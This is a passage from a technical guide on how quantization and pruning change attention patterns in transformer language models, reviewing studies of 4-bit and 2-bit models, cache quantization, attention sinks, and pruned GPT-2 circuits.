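5. **Patch from coarse to fine.** Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, then moving to individual components and finally to paths. In a cross-model comparison, the residual stream narrows down the layers, and head outputs, patterns and values narrow down the cause.

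6. **Test the shortlisted heads together.** Single-head effects may not add up. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating suspected backups as a group also reduces the risk of dismissing a head because another has replaced it.

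7. **Repeat the main result on new prompts.** Heads chosen for their large drift on one set of texts will tend to look less extreme on another. The new prompts should vary the names, their order and the sentence template, because a patching result covers only the kinds of prompt tested.

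## Checking a quantized model

Quantization changes an attention pattern mainly because rounding slightly shifts each token's score before the softmax. How much the pattern changes depends on how much these shifts differ between tokens and how much attention each token already had.

### From rounding error to attention drift

Suppose quantization changes a head's query from $q$ to $q + \Delta q$ and the key of token $j$ from $k_j$ to $k_j + \Delta k_j$. The score of that token then changes by

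$$e_j = \frac{\Delta q \cdot k_j + q \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

In a model with quantized weights, $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k_j$ come from the rounded query and key matrices and from errors that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. If $p$ is the reference pattern, the softmax turns the score errors into the changed pattern

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j \exp(e_j)}{\sum_m p_m \exp(e_m)}$$

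The log ratio $\log(p_j/p'_j)$ is therefore $\log \sum_m p_m \exp(e_m) - e_j$. Averaging it over the reference pattern gives the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \log \mathbb{E}_p[\exp(e)] - \mathbb{E}_p[e]$$

For small errors, the divergence is about half the variance of $e$ under $p$ (the section on measures gives this approximation). If every token has the same error, the two terms cancel and the divergence is zero.

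Suppose quantization adds errors of (0, 1) to a head's scores for two visible tokens. Attention of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.768, 0.232), a divergence of 0.059 nats, while attention of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.269, 0.731), a divergence of 0.120 nats. The same error causes about twice the divergence when attention is evenly split. The half-variance approximation gives 0.045 and 0.125 nats, so it is already somewhat inaccurate for errors of this size.

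*DeCo-Attention* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies video-generation models that compute attention in 4 bits, and derives a similar rule for individual attention weights. For small errors, each weight changes by a fraction $e_j - \bar{e}$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average error under the reference pattern. In the paper's 4-bit runs, some of these centered errors exceeded 1. At that size the rule fails, and most of a head's attention can move to a different token.

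If rounding shifts every key by the same vector, all the scores in a row change by the same amount, so the attention pattern does not change. Shifting every query by the same vector does change the pattern, because the shift has a different dot product with each key.

Random score errors can make attention either more or less concentrated. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to one token, whose score is exact, and spreads the rest over 1,000 others, whose scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. As D'Alberto notes, random errors with variance $\sigma^2$ raise the average exponential of a score by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, here 1.65. The 1,000 tokens' share rises from 10% to about 15%, so attention becomes less concentrated. But if a head spread its attention evenly over the same 1,000 tokens, these errors would lower its entropy by about 0.5 nats,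 because some tokens would receive more attention and others less. Rounding may therefore have damaged a head even if its entropy fell.

A direct way to check a head is to save its scores from both models, subtract them to get $e$, and report the standard deviation of $e$ under the reference pattern. A standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.005 nats of KL divergence. The right way to run the comparison depends on which numbers the quantization scheme rounds:

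| What the scheme rounds | Source of score errors in a layer | How to run the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | The layer itself and earlier layers | One pass over the saved text |
| Value, output and MLP matrices | Earlier layers only | One pass, comparing head outputs too |
| Activations | The layer itself and earlier layers | One pass with the low-precision arithmetic switched on |
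| Cached keys | The layer's stored keys and earlier layers | Token by token, reading from the cache |
| Cached values | Earlier layers only | Token by token, comparing head outputs too |

Testing a quantized cache requires running the model one token at a time, because in a single pass the software may compute attention from the original keys before storing them in fewer bits. The comparison would then miss the effect of rounding. The reference model should also run one token at a time.

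### Attention at 4 bits and at 2 bits

Zhou and colleagues measured attention patterns in language models before and after quantization. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and repeated parts of the study on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their main quantization method was GPTQ, which rounds weights in blocks and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error. The models had to complete facts of 39 types, such as a country's capital or a person's profession. Each type had a fixed sentence template, so the researchers knew which token ended the subject's name.

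A fact counted as lost if the reference model got it right and the 4-bit model got it wrong. Llama lost 2,116 of 7,777 facts, or 27%, and the other three models lost about 12%. The main attention measurements use only the lost facts, so they probably overstate the drift on typical text. The 4-bit model's attention patterns were indeed closer to the reference model's on the facts it kept.

Even on the lost facts, attention at 4 bits stayed close to the reference, with only slightly higher entropy. At 2 bits, normalized entropy was high in every layer, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence at the last token of the subject rose sharply. Attention had spread out and also moved to other tokens. Both results are averaged over heads, so the 4-bit average could hide a few badly damaged heads.

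When the 4-bit model was wrong, the correct answer typically remained among its top five candidates. At 2 bits, the correct answer's rank fell into the thousands, and the model produced common words such as "the".

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the 4-bit model still computed answers the same way as the reference model. Setting activations to zero hurt the reference and 4-bit models at the same position, the last token of the subject. Copying the reference model's activations into the 4-bit model at that token, in the early layers, made the correct answer more likely. In the 2-bit model, setting activations to zero revealed no clear critical position, and copying the subject's activations had little effect. The researchers call the 4-bit failure "signal degradation" and the 2-bit failure "computation collapse".

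The collapse also affected the MLPs. Llama's MLPs use a gate whose sign helps determine whether a neuron is active. At 2 bits, more than 30% of these signs flipped, and the set of most active neurons overlapped with the reference model's by only about a tenth. The similarity of the MLP outputs fell from about 0.8 at 4 bits to near zero at 2 bits. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between two sets of internal representations, showed that layers of the 4-bit model still matched their counterparts in the reference model, but layers of the 2-bit model did not.

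The results were similar with AWQ, which rescales channels before rounding to limit the effect of large activations. On the 2,116 facts that Llama lost under GPTQ, AWQ models got 28.2% right at 4 bits, 18.0% at 3 bits and none at 2 bits. Normalized entropy in the 2-bit model exceeded 0.80 in the middle and late layers. In the 3- and 4-bit models, attention stayed close to the reference even though they got most of these facts wrong. Small attention drift is therefore weak evidence that a quantized model still answers correctly.

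On broader tests, the accuracy of Llama under GPTQ fell most on mathematics:

| Test | Reference | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

For GSM8K, the researchers tracked attention entropy as each model generated its own answer. The 4-bit curve stayed close to the reference, while the 2-bit curve was high from the start. The high entropy at the first step is easier to interpret than the later parts of the curves, because both models have processed the same prompt at that point. After that, the texts differ, and the 2-bit answers were about twice as long, with a median of 151 tokens instead of 77.

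This study covers only quantized weights, and its causal tests cover only factual recall. It gives no direct evidence about models with low-precision activations or about which heads fail in long reasoning.

### Finding and repairing the damaged layers

Quantizing the first layer alone, then the first two, and so on, while leaving the rest at full precision, shows where the damage begins. When Zhou and colleagues did this with Llama at 2 bits, accuracy on the facts that the 4-bit model had kept fell from 100% to 65.5% with one layer quantized, 41.7% with two and 2.5% with six. The later layers could not recover the lost information. At 4 bits, the early layers were also the most sensitive in Llama and Mistral, while Qwen and Gemma lost accuracy more evenly across their layers.

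This guided a repair of the 4-bit models that required no retraining. For Llama and Mistral, the researchers kept the first two layers at 8 bits, which raised the average to 4.25 bits per weight. For Qwen and Gemma, they protected weights with heavy-tailed distributions, for an average of 4.1 bits. They then found the layer whose intermediate prediction was most confident and amplified its logits by a factor of 2 to 9, depending on the model. The table gives accuracy on the facts each model had lost:

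| Model | Protected weights only | Protected weights and amplified logits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 64.1% |

The starting accuracy was 0% because the test used only facts that the 4-bit models got wrong. Almost any change to the rounding would correct some of these answers. Switching from GPTQ to AWQ, for instance, corrected 28% of Llama's wrong answers. The table also doesn't show how many correct answers the repair made wrong, so a fair test should include facts that the quantized model still got right. Amplifying logits acts on the output, so its success doesn't show whether attention recovered.

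Neither similar protection nor adding a low-rank correction to the quantized weights rescued the 2-bit models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such models need retraining.

### Neuron counts at 4 and 8 bits

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of several models with the 16-bit originals and found no change drastic enough to discourage quantization. In OPT-6.7B, for example, 23.35% of first-layer neurons never became active at 16 bits, compared with 23.43% at 4 bits. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4%, but 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% on detecting toxic comments, and 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% on judging film reviews.

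These measurements cover MLP neurons in the first, middle and last layers, and they don't show whether attention patterns changed. A count can also stay the same while the neurons being counted change, so the overlap that Zhou and colleagues measured is more informative. Some counts did change substantially. In the first layer of Mistral-7B, on a single question-answering dataset, the number of neurons with a strong influence on the prediction fell from 513 at 16 bits to 142 at 4 bits.

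### Which part of attention is most sensitive

A natural guess is that queries and keys need the most precision, since their errors pass through an exponential. He and colleagues found this in the video model Wan2.2. In the three layers most sensitive to rounding, they rounded one half of the attention computation at a time and measured the relative error in attention's output:

| Number format | Only queries and keys rounded | Only probabilities and values rounded |
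|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| 4-bit floating point (NVFP4) | 30.1% | 7.1% |

Zhou and colleagues got the opposite order when they rounded weights. They quantized one part of each model to 4 bits and tested it on the facts that the fully quantized model had lost. Lower accuracy means that the part is more sensitive:

| Model | Query and key matrices | Value matrices | Output matrices | All MLP matrices |
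|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.7% | 54.4% | 88.6% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.9% | 65.7% | 89.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0% | 69.0% | 78.9% | 49.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.1% | 61.1% | 81.8% | 54.1% |

In all four models, rounding the value matrices did more harm than rounding the query and key matrices together, even though Llama's value matrices have only a fifth as many weights as the other two combined. A layer's value matrix affects attention patterns only in later layers, so checking patterns alone would miss the layer where this damage starts.

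The two studies' findings are compatible because they rounded different things. He and colleagues rounded the queries and keys in a video model that attends over tens of thousands of tokens, and measured numerical error. Zhou and colleagues rounded the matrices that produce queries and keys, and measured whether a language model recalled a fact. For training in 4 bits, Ding and colleagues rounded the query-key product but found the product of probabilities and values too sensitive to round. An analyst has to test each part of the model at hand rather than assume which parts are most sensitive.

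### What weight histograms can and can't show

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) looked in the weights themselves for parts sensitive to quantization. They used llama.cpp, a program for running language models, to quantize four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight formats, from 8 bits down to 2. They compared the distribution of weights in each attention matrix before and after. The query and key matrices changed most. In the 3-bit format Q3_K, the KL divergence between their original and quantized distributions exceeded 5.0, while it was near zero for the value and output matrices.

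This divergence measures the difference between histograms of stored weights, not between attention patterns. A histogram also doesn't record each weight's position, so shuffling all the weights in a query matrix would ruin the head without changing the histogram.

The spike at 3 bits is odd, because the divergence for queries and keys was only about 0.75 in the 2-bit format Q2_K. Cosine similarity between the original and rounded weights, averaged over the four kinds of matrix, fell sharply only at 2 bits. If 3-bit rounding did more damage than 2-bit rounding, cosine similarity should have been lower at 3 bits than at 2.

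Histogram binning could produce such a spike. Suppose the original weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and rounding moves each to the nearest of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. With four equal bins, the two histograms are identical and the divergence is zero. With twelve, the rounded weights occupy four bins and leave eight empty. The divergence from the original to the rounded weights is then infinite, so software usually puts a tiny number in each empty bin. The divergence is 7.2 nats if that number is 0.000001 and 13.3 nats if it is 0.0000000001. The cosine similarity between the original and rounded weights is 0.97 in every case, because it doesn't depend on the bins.

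The formats of llama.cpp make this explanation plausible. Q4_0, Q5_0 and Q3_K store a scale for each block of weights, so every block has a level at zero, and many small weights round to exactly that value. Q4_K, Q5_K and Q2_K also store an offset, which puts the levels of different blocks in different places and smooths the combined histogram. In the averages over all four kinds of matrix, the divergence spiked for Q5_0, Q4_0 and Q3_K and was lower for Q5_K and Q4_K. But Rababah and colleagues also report that the mean, spread and shape of the weights in Q5_0 closely matched the original. They don't state the number of bins, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Repeating the measurement with several bin counts would test it. The relative error $\|\hat{W} - W\| / \|W\|$, where $\hat{W}$ is the rounded matrix, doesn't depend on bins.

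The value and output matrices may diverge little because the K formats in llama.cpp mix bit widths and often store these matrices in more bits than the query and key matrices. The paper doesn't give the bit width of each matrix, so part of the apparent sensitivity of queries and keys may reflect how the program distributed the bits. Listing the storage type of every matrix in the quantized file would settle this for a given model.

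In the comparison of outputs, the original and quantized models also seem to have run under different conditions, perhaps in different software. The perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 8.16 to 10.23 at 8 bits, then only to 10.50 in the 4-bit format Q4_K. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes very little, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests the 8-bit Llama almost matched the reference. The 8-bit version is therefore a safer baseline than the original for these results, including the paper's counts of answers that both models got right.

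A simulation by D'Alberto shows how little a histogram can reveal about attention. After a random rotation, three kinds of artificial keys with 1,024 components had practically identical histograms. But after quantization, the KL divergence of the attention patterns was around 0.1 nats for heavy-tailed keys and between 1 and 10 nats for keys confined to a small subspace. The difference came from the relations between components, which a histogram discards.

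### Cached keys and values

While generating text, a model keeps a cache of keys and values that grows with every token. Quantizing this cache saves memory, but rounding a key affects the attention of every later token that uses it.

D'Alberto compared three ways of storing the cache with the same number of bits. The first rounds keys and values. The second rotates both before rounding and uses one bit of each value to correct the remaining error. The third also uses one bit of each key this way. At 4 bits, correcting the keys made attention worse. The median KL divergence was 0.377 nats, compared with 0.167 when only the values were corrected, and the average recall of the five most attended tokens was 0.789 instead of 0.831.

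The section on measures mentioned a single curve linking KL divergence to top-five recall for all three schemes. The simulations gave a similar curve for the direction of the head's output, and D'Alberto concludes that KL divergence alone predicts both. If this held generally, an engineer could compare cache formats using only KL divergence.

The evidence for it is narrow, because both curves come from artificial heavy-tailed keys at 4 bits. At 3 bits, the scheme with the slightly lower median divergence (0.453 against 0.497) had worse recall. When the query closely matched a single key, the two rotated schemes had almost the same output error from 3 bits up, although D'Alberto reports that KL divergence still distinguished them. The notes' claim that correcting the keys raises the divergence at every bit width conflicts with their own table, which shows a lower median at 2, 3, 5 and 7 bits.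 According to another passage, KL divergence is insufficient because an average can hide rare cases in which the most attended token changes.

Rounded values need a separate measurement in any case, since they don't enter the pattern. Their effect depends on how concentrated attention is. If the errors in different value vectors are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each component, the error in the attention-weighted sum has variance

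$$\sigma^2 \sum_j p_j^2$$

A head that reads equally from 100 tokens averages out most of the error, reducing its standard deviation from $\sigma$ for a single token to $0.1\sigma$. A head that reads from only one token gets no such reduction, so heads that copy a single name or number need the closest checking when a scheme stores values in few bits.

A careful check of a quantized cache would report the average and a high percentile of both the KL divergence caused by quantizing the keys and the change in head output caused by quantizing the values. Both measurements need the model's own keys and values, because real caches may not resemble any of the artificial distributions.

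### Attention sinks and outliers

Transformers often have activation outliers, a few components that are far larger than the rest. These outliers make quantization less accurate because the numbers in a group share one scale. Suppose a 4-bit format rounds each number to a whole multiple of the scale, from −7 to 7, and a group contains 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and 40. The scale must be about 5.7 to cover the 40, so the other three numbers all round to zero. Without the 40, the scale would be about 0.11 and those three would round to 0.34, −0.46 and 0.80.

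Outliers and attention sinks appear to have a common cause. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) linked outliers to heads that learn to leave the residual stream unchanged by attending almost only to tokens with small value vectors. The softmax can't give the remaining tokens exactly zero weight, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, which produces very large activations elsewhere in the network. The researchers trained models with a softmax that can output exact zeros, or with a gate that can shut off a head's output. These models had much smaller outliers and were easier to run with 8-bit activations.

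Outliers also cause errors in floating-point formats, which round each number by up to a fixed fraction of its size. He and colleagues put this fraction at 1/16 for 8-bit floating point and 1/4 for NVFP4. A key component of 40 can therefore be off by 2.5 in 8-bit floating point and by 10 in NVFP4, and the query multiplies that error. With the same per-block scales, 8-bit floating point gave an error of 12.6% on the video model's most sensitive layers, compared with about 1% for 8-bit integers. Finer scales alone can't fix this, because the rounding error stays proportional to each number.

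A common remedy is to rotate queries and keys by the same matrix before rounding. In exact arithmetic, this leaves every dot product unchanged, but it spreads an outlier over all components. In D'Alberto's simulations, as the tails of the key distribution grew heavier, the directional error of 4-bit keys rounded without rotation rose from 0.029 to 0.202, while that of rotated keys stayed at 0.027. He and colleagues add a correction along the few directions that hold most of the remaining error, which reduced the output error on the sensitive layers from 18.7% to 2.8%.

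Rounding errors at the sink can greatly change the head's output even when the divergence is small. Suppose the sink holds 95% of the attention and rounding lowers its score by 1 relative to the other tokens. The KL divergence is only 0.032 nats, but the other tokens' combined share rises from 5% to 12.5%, so they contribute 2.5 times as much to the output. If rounding raised the sink's score by 1 instead, their share would fall to 1.9%.

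A check of a quantized model should measure the sink mass in every head and the largest activations at the sink token. If the scheme rounds activations, it helps to repeat the measurements with only the sink token's activations at full precision. If the results then move much closer to the original model's, that would show that outliers at the sink token cause much of the drift.

### Calibrating to preserve attention

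Most quantization methods choose their scales to keep each matrix's output close to the original. This can be a poor way to preserve attention, because errors in queries and keys matter only through their effect on the pattern. Matching the scores instead is better but still imperfect. For a head with attention of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), adding 1 to all three scores gives a mean squared error of 1 but doesn't change the pattern. Adding 1 to only the last score gives a mean squared error of 0.33 and changes the pattern by 0.007 nats. Minimizing squared error would therefore lead to the second outcome, even though the first preserves the pattern exactly.

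Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA-Q*, choose the scales for queries and keys by minimizing the KL divergence between the original and quantized attention patterns. They tested this on Depth Anything, a model that estimates distances from a single photograph, with 4-bit weights and activations. The table gives the average relative error in distance on indoor and street scenes:

| What the calibration matches | Indoor (NYUv2) | Street (KITTI) |
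|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys separately | 0.191 | 0.324 |
| Attention scores | 0.184 | 0.300 |
| Attention patterns | 0.144 | 0.249 |
| Full-precision model | 0.046 | 0.080 |

Matching the patterns closed about a third of the gap to full precision. Adding a learned correction for shifts in the intermediate features reduced the errors further, to 0.102 and 0.184. These image models have at most a few hundred megabytes of weights, so the size of the gain may not carry over to language models.

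*From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts GPTQ weights for GPT-2 small to match the original model's attention patterns and attention output, leaving the MLPs at full precision. This improved 18 of 21 configurations. At 4 bits, the model worked better even though the relative error in the weights rose from 0.174 to 0.208, while the error in attention fell from 0.238 to 0.160. The paper attributes 88% of the gain to matching the patterns. Matching only the output also reduced the error in attention, but perplexity got worse.

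The benefit was smaller in a larger model, Mistral-7B. At 3 bits, again with only the query, key and value matrices quantized, this adjustment changed perplexity by at most 0.17 in either direction. Using the same attention objective to decide which layers should get more bits helped much more. In one test, perplexity was 4.82 at full precision, 8.74 with 3 bits everywhere and 5.23 when more sensitive layers got more bits.

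The advantage disappeared once the MLPs were compressed too. When all of Mistral-7B's linear layers were quantized to an average of 4.5 bits, a simple rule that assigns bits by matrix type gave a perplexity of 6.93, and the attention-based method gave 7.16. In GPT-2, the error in attention no longer tracked perplexity, and the adjustment that had helped before made perplexity worse at every size. In one experiment, the error that the method minimized within each block fell by a factor of 4.6 while perplexity rose by a factor of 32. All these results come from a single random seed.

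Keeping calibration text out of the probe set matters even more for a model calibrated this way, because the method minimized attention drift on that text. The check also needs an output measure, such as perplexity or the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities.

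## Checking a pruned model

Pruning can change a model's average attention statistics in two ways. Removed heads may still produce patterns, and the remaining heads may attend differently because their input has changed. A check has to separate the two because only the remaining heads can affect the output.

### What a removed head still computes

When pruning sets a head's query and key weights to zero, all its scores are equal and the softmax gives every visible token the same share. At position $i$,

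$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{i}, \qquad H = \log i$$

At the 100th token, the head gives 1% of its attention to each token, with an entropy of 4.61 nats. The head isn't using information from any of these tokens, although this entropy makes it look extremely unfocused.

GPT-2 also adds a constant vector, or bias, to every query and key. If pruning leaves the biases, all the keys are still identical and the attention pattern is still uniform. In a model that rotates queries and keys according to position, leftover biases can produce scores that depend on distance, so the pattern may be uneven even though it doesn't depend on the text.

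Some software prunes a head by multiplying its output by zero, leaving its queries and keys unchanged. The head then adds nothing to the residual stream but still produces an ordinary-looking attention pattern.

Removing MLP neurons changes attention patterns only indirectly, by changing the residual stream that later heads take as input. In GPT-2, the first layer's heads come before any MLP, so any change in their patterns beyond the noise floor points to an error in the comparison.

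### Twelve pruned versions of GPT-2

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, a 2026 preprint, Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured attention and tested a known circuit in the same pruned models. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. They chose what to remove by the size of its weights (magnitude pruning) or at random, and did not retrain the models.

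The models then chose between "Mary" and "John" in 300 sentences of the indirect-object task. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. A negative logit difference means that the wrong name gets a higher logit than the right one on average. The perplexity figures come from a set of simple stories.

| Removed | Entropy (nats) | Attention to first token | Cosine similarity to reference | Logit difference | Accuracy | Perplexity |
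|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.01 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2.94 | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, magnitude | 2.71 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| 30% of heads, random | 2.60 | 0.28 | 0.70 | −0.71 | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, magnitude | 2.19 | 0.39 | 0.78 | −2.48 | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, random | 1.64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | −0.90 | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| 50% of heads, magnitude | 3.14 | 0.18 | 0.66 | −0.20 | 45.7% | 41.2 |
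| 50% of heads, random | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 31.0% | 140.7 |
| 50% of neurons, magnitude | 2.34 | 0.36 | 0.71 | −1.32 | 33.7% | 262.3 |
| 50% of neurons, random | 2.05 | 0.44 | 0.88 | −0.50 | 38.2% | 300.5 |
| 70% of heads, magnitude | 3.56 | 0.10 | 0.52 | −0.11 | 47.9% | 83.8 |
| 70% of heads, random | 3.54 | 0.15 | 0.48 | −0.24 | 41.6% | 538.4 |
| 70% of neurons, magnitude | 2.41 | 0.31 | 0.63 | −0.69 | 42.2% | 18,934 |
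| 70% of neurons, random | 1.48 | 0.55 | 0.82 | −0.04 | 47.9% | 1,126 |

All twelve models failed the task, so the study compares different kinds of failure and can't show how much drift a working model tolerates. Entropy was a poor guide to the failures. It rose by 1.55 nats when magnitude pruning removed 70% of the heads, which left the model close to guessing. It rose by only 0.17 nats when magnitude pruning removed 30% of the neurons, but that model chose the wrong name in more than four sentences out of five. Random neuron pruning at 30% and 70% lowered entropy, but accuracy collapsed.

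Comparing patterns token by token worked better. After 30% magnitude neuron pruning, the average cosine similarity between each head's pattern and the original was 0.775, slightly lower than the 0.795 after 30% magnitude head pruning. The standard deviation across heads was 0.09 after neuron pruning and 0.33 after head pruning. Neuron pruning therefore changed most heads by a similar amount, while head pruning changed some far more than others.

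The model with 30% of its neurons pruned by magnitude had lower perplexity than the model with 30% of its heads pruned at random, although it did much worse on names. Its perplexity was still more than six times the original model's, so even a basic perplexity check would have rejected it. Unlike perplexity, CKA of the models' internal representations ranked it as the most changed of the four models pruned by 30%.

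### How much of the rise is dilution?

The preprint attributes the higher entropy after head pruning to the zeroed heads. It doesn't check whether they account for the whole rise, but its averages make a rough calculation possible. Let $f$ be the share of heads removed and $\bar H$ the new average entropy. If the surviving heads kept the original average of 2.013 nats, the zeroed heads would need an average entropy of

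$$\frac{\bar H - (1-f) \times 2.013}{f}$$

The table applies this to magnitude pruning. It also gives the lowest possible first-token attention if the remaining heads kept their original average of 0.421, assuming that the zeroed heads put no attention on the first token.

| Heads removed | Entropy needed in zeroed heads | Lowest first-token attention with unchanged survivors | Reported first-token attention |
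|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 nats | 0.295 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 4.3 nats | 0.211 | 0.178 |
| 70% | 4.2 nats | 0.126 | 0.098 |

Heads with uniform attention have an average entropy of 4.2 to 4.3 nats on texts of about 180 to 200 tokens. The preprint doesn't give the length of its texts, but the required entropy is plausible and almost the same at all three levels. Including zeroed heads in the average could therefore explain the whole rise.

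At every level, first-token attention fell by more than dilution can explain. Either the removed heads had attended to the first token more than average, or the remaining heads attended to it less after pruning.

The reported spread in cosine similarity also shows that at least some surviving heads changed their attention patterns after 50% magnitude pruning. If every survivor had kept its exact pattern, half the heads would have a similarity of 1, and the other half would need to average 0.31 to produce the reported mean of 0.657. The standard deviation would then be at least 0.34, but the preprint reports 0.31. The same calculation shows that some survivors changed at 70% pruning, but it is inconclusive at 30%. Separate figures for the surviving heads would be needed to find out how much they contributed to the changes in entropy and first-token attention.

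The preprint defines effective support as the exponential of mean entropy, which would be 7.49 tokens for the reference model, but it reports 11.38. The researchers probably took the exponential for each head and then averaged. If so, the zeroed heads would need an effective support of 68 or 69 tokens at all three levels. That corresponds to an entropy of 4.2 nats, which fits the dilution estimate.

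### Heads that attend to the wrong name

Direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each head adds to the logit difference, distinguishes two kinds of failure in these models. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call them zeroing and inversion:

| Type of head | Reference | 50% of heads removed by magnitude | 30% of neurons removed by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.58 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | 0 | 0.48 |
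| Backup name movers | 0.43 | 0 | −0.51 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Pruning half the heads by magnitude removed the ones that write the answer. The removed heads put 0.067 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.133 on "John", which matches uniform attention over 15 tokens when "John" appears twice.

Neuron pruning left all 26 heads of the circuit in place, but name movers now attended to "John". One gave "John" 0.65 of its attention and "Mary" 0.05, and another gave them 0.60 and 0.12. The weights of these heads were unchanged, so the shift must have come from the residual stream. The heads seem to have worked as usual, but on the wrong name. Name movers raised the logit of "John", and negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, now favored "Mary".

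The four types of misdirected head account for about 3.3 points of the 5.4-point fall in the logit difference. Other heads and the MLPs account for the rest.

Removing more neurons raised accuracy on this test but made the model worse. With 30%, 50% and 70% of neurons removed, accuracy was 17.7%, 33.7% and 42.2%, while perplexity climbed from 75 to almost 19,000. According to Faumi and Sumanathilaka, accuracy moved back towards 50% because heavier pruning damaged the residual stream so badly that the heads could no longer distinguish the names consistently.

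Random head pruning caused a milder inversion. The researchers used path patching to measure how much influence was lost along four routes through the circuit. After magnitude pruning of 30% of the heads, the last route, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, lost 87% of its effect, while the other three lost 37% to 67%. Random pruning reduced the effects of the four routes by 91% to 201%, where a reduction above 100% means that the effect reversed. Random pruning had removed earlier heads that the surviving name movers depended on.

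The preprint is inconsistent about which neurons magnitude pruning removed. According to the methods section, it removed the lowest-norm neurons, but according to the results, the model failed because it lost the largest ones. If the methods section is right, removing small neurons did more harm than removing random ones. One possible explanation is that a single cutoff for the whole model removed most of the neurons in one early layer. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that reconstructs a model's internal activations, had a relative error of 156 at layer 1 of the inverted model, compared with 0.44 for the reference. Counting the removed neurons in each layer would test this explanation.

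### A circuit that depends on MLPs

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested the twelve models on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits must be greater than 32. GPT-2 small relies mainly on its MLPs for this task and completed the prompts correctly 94.0% of the time.

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, magnitude | 66.1% | 53.5% | 17.7% |
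| Heads, random | 49.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Neurons, magnitude | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neurons, random | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the name task, pruning neurons damaged the information that the important heads read. For this behaviour, it removed part of the computation itself, and intact heads could not compensate. Attention patterns are therefore less useful for checking this behaviour, because much of the damage can bypass attention.

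The path-patching results for this task probably contain an error, because the figures for random neuron pruning at 30% and 50% are identical on all four routes. The study covers one small model, two artificial tasks and one random seed. The two kinds of failure it reports are worth looking for in a larger model, but it can't show how common they are there.

### Wider attention with lower perplexity

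The heads that survive pruning can change greatly without harming performance on a chosen benchmark. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained an on-off switch for every head in GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, leaving all weights fixed. The training rewarded switching heads off but penalised any increase in prediction error. They used the WikiText-103 benchmark for one set of switches and LAMBADA for another.

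The WikiText switches removed 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, yet perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorised, the pruned model completed 473 word for word, down from 5,540 before pruning. Removing the same number of heads at random also suppressed memorised text, but raised perplexity to 146.8.

Average entropy per active head on memorised text rose from 1.27 to 3.53 nats in GPT-2-XL and from 2.08 to 3.65 nats in Pythia-2.8B. The selection effect described earlier could explain some of this rise, but the totals show that it can't explain all of it.

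The 471 surviving heads of GPT-2-XL had a combined entropy of 1,664 nats, more than the 1,528 nats of all 1,200 heads before pruning. Entropy can't be negative, so the surviving heads' total must have risen by at least 136 nats, or an average of 0.29 per head. The same calculation gives an average rise of at least 0.25 nats per head for Pythia-2.8B. In both models, the surviving heads therefore spread their attention more widely on average after pruning.

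The researchers suggest that this weakened the models' recall of memorised text. In GPT-2-XL, the number of attention rows per active head with more than 95% of their weight on one token fell by 30% on memorised text and by 7% on other text. The gap between the model's top two logits halved on memorised text but barely changed on other text. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't restore the original attention patterns to see whether recall came back.

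Despite the improved perplexity, damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed, because the paper reports each pruned model's score only on the benchmark that guided its pruning. The random baseline for GPT-2-XL also looks unreliable, because its memorisation counts are exactly the same with 471 active heads as with 642.

### Choosing which heads to remove

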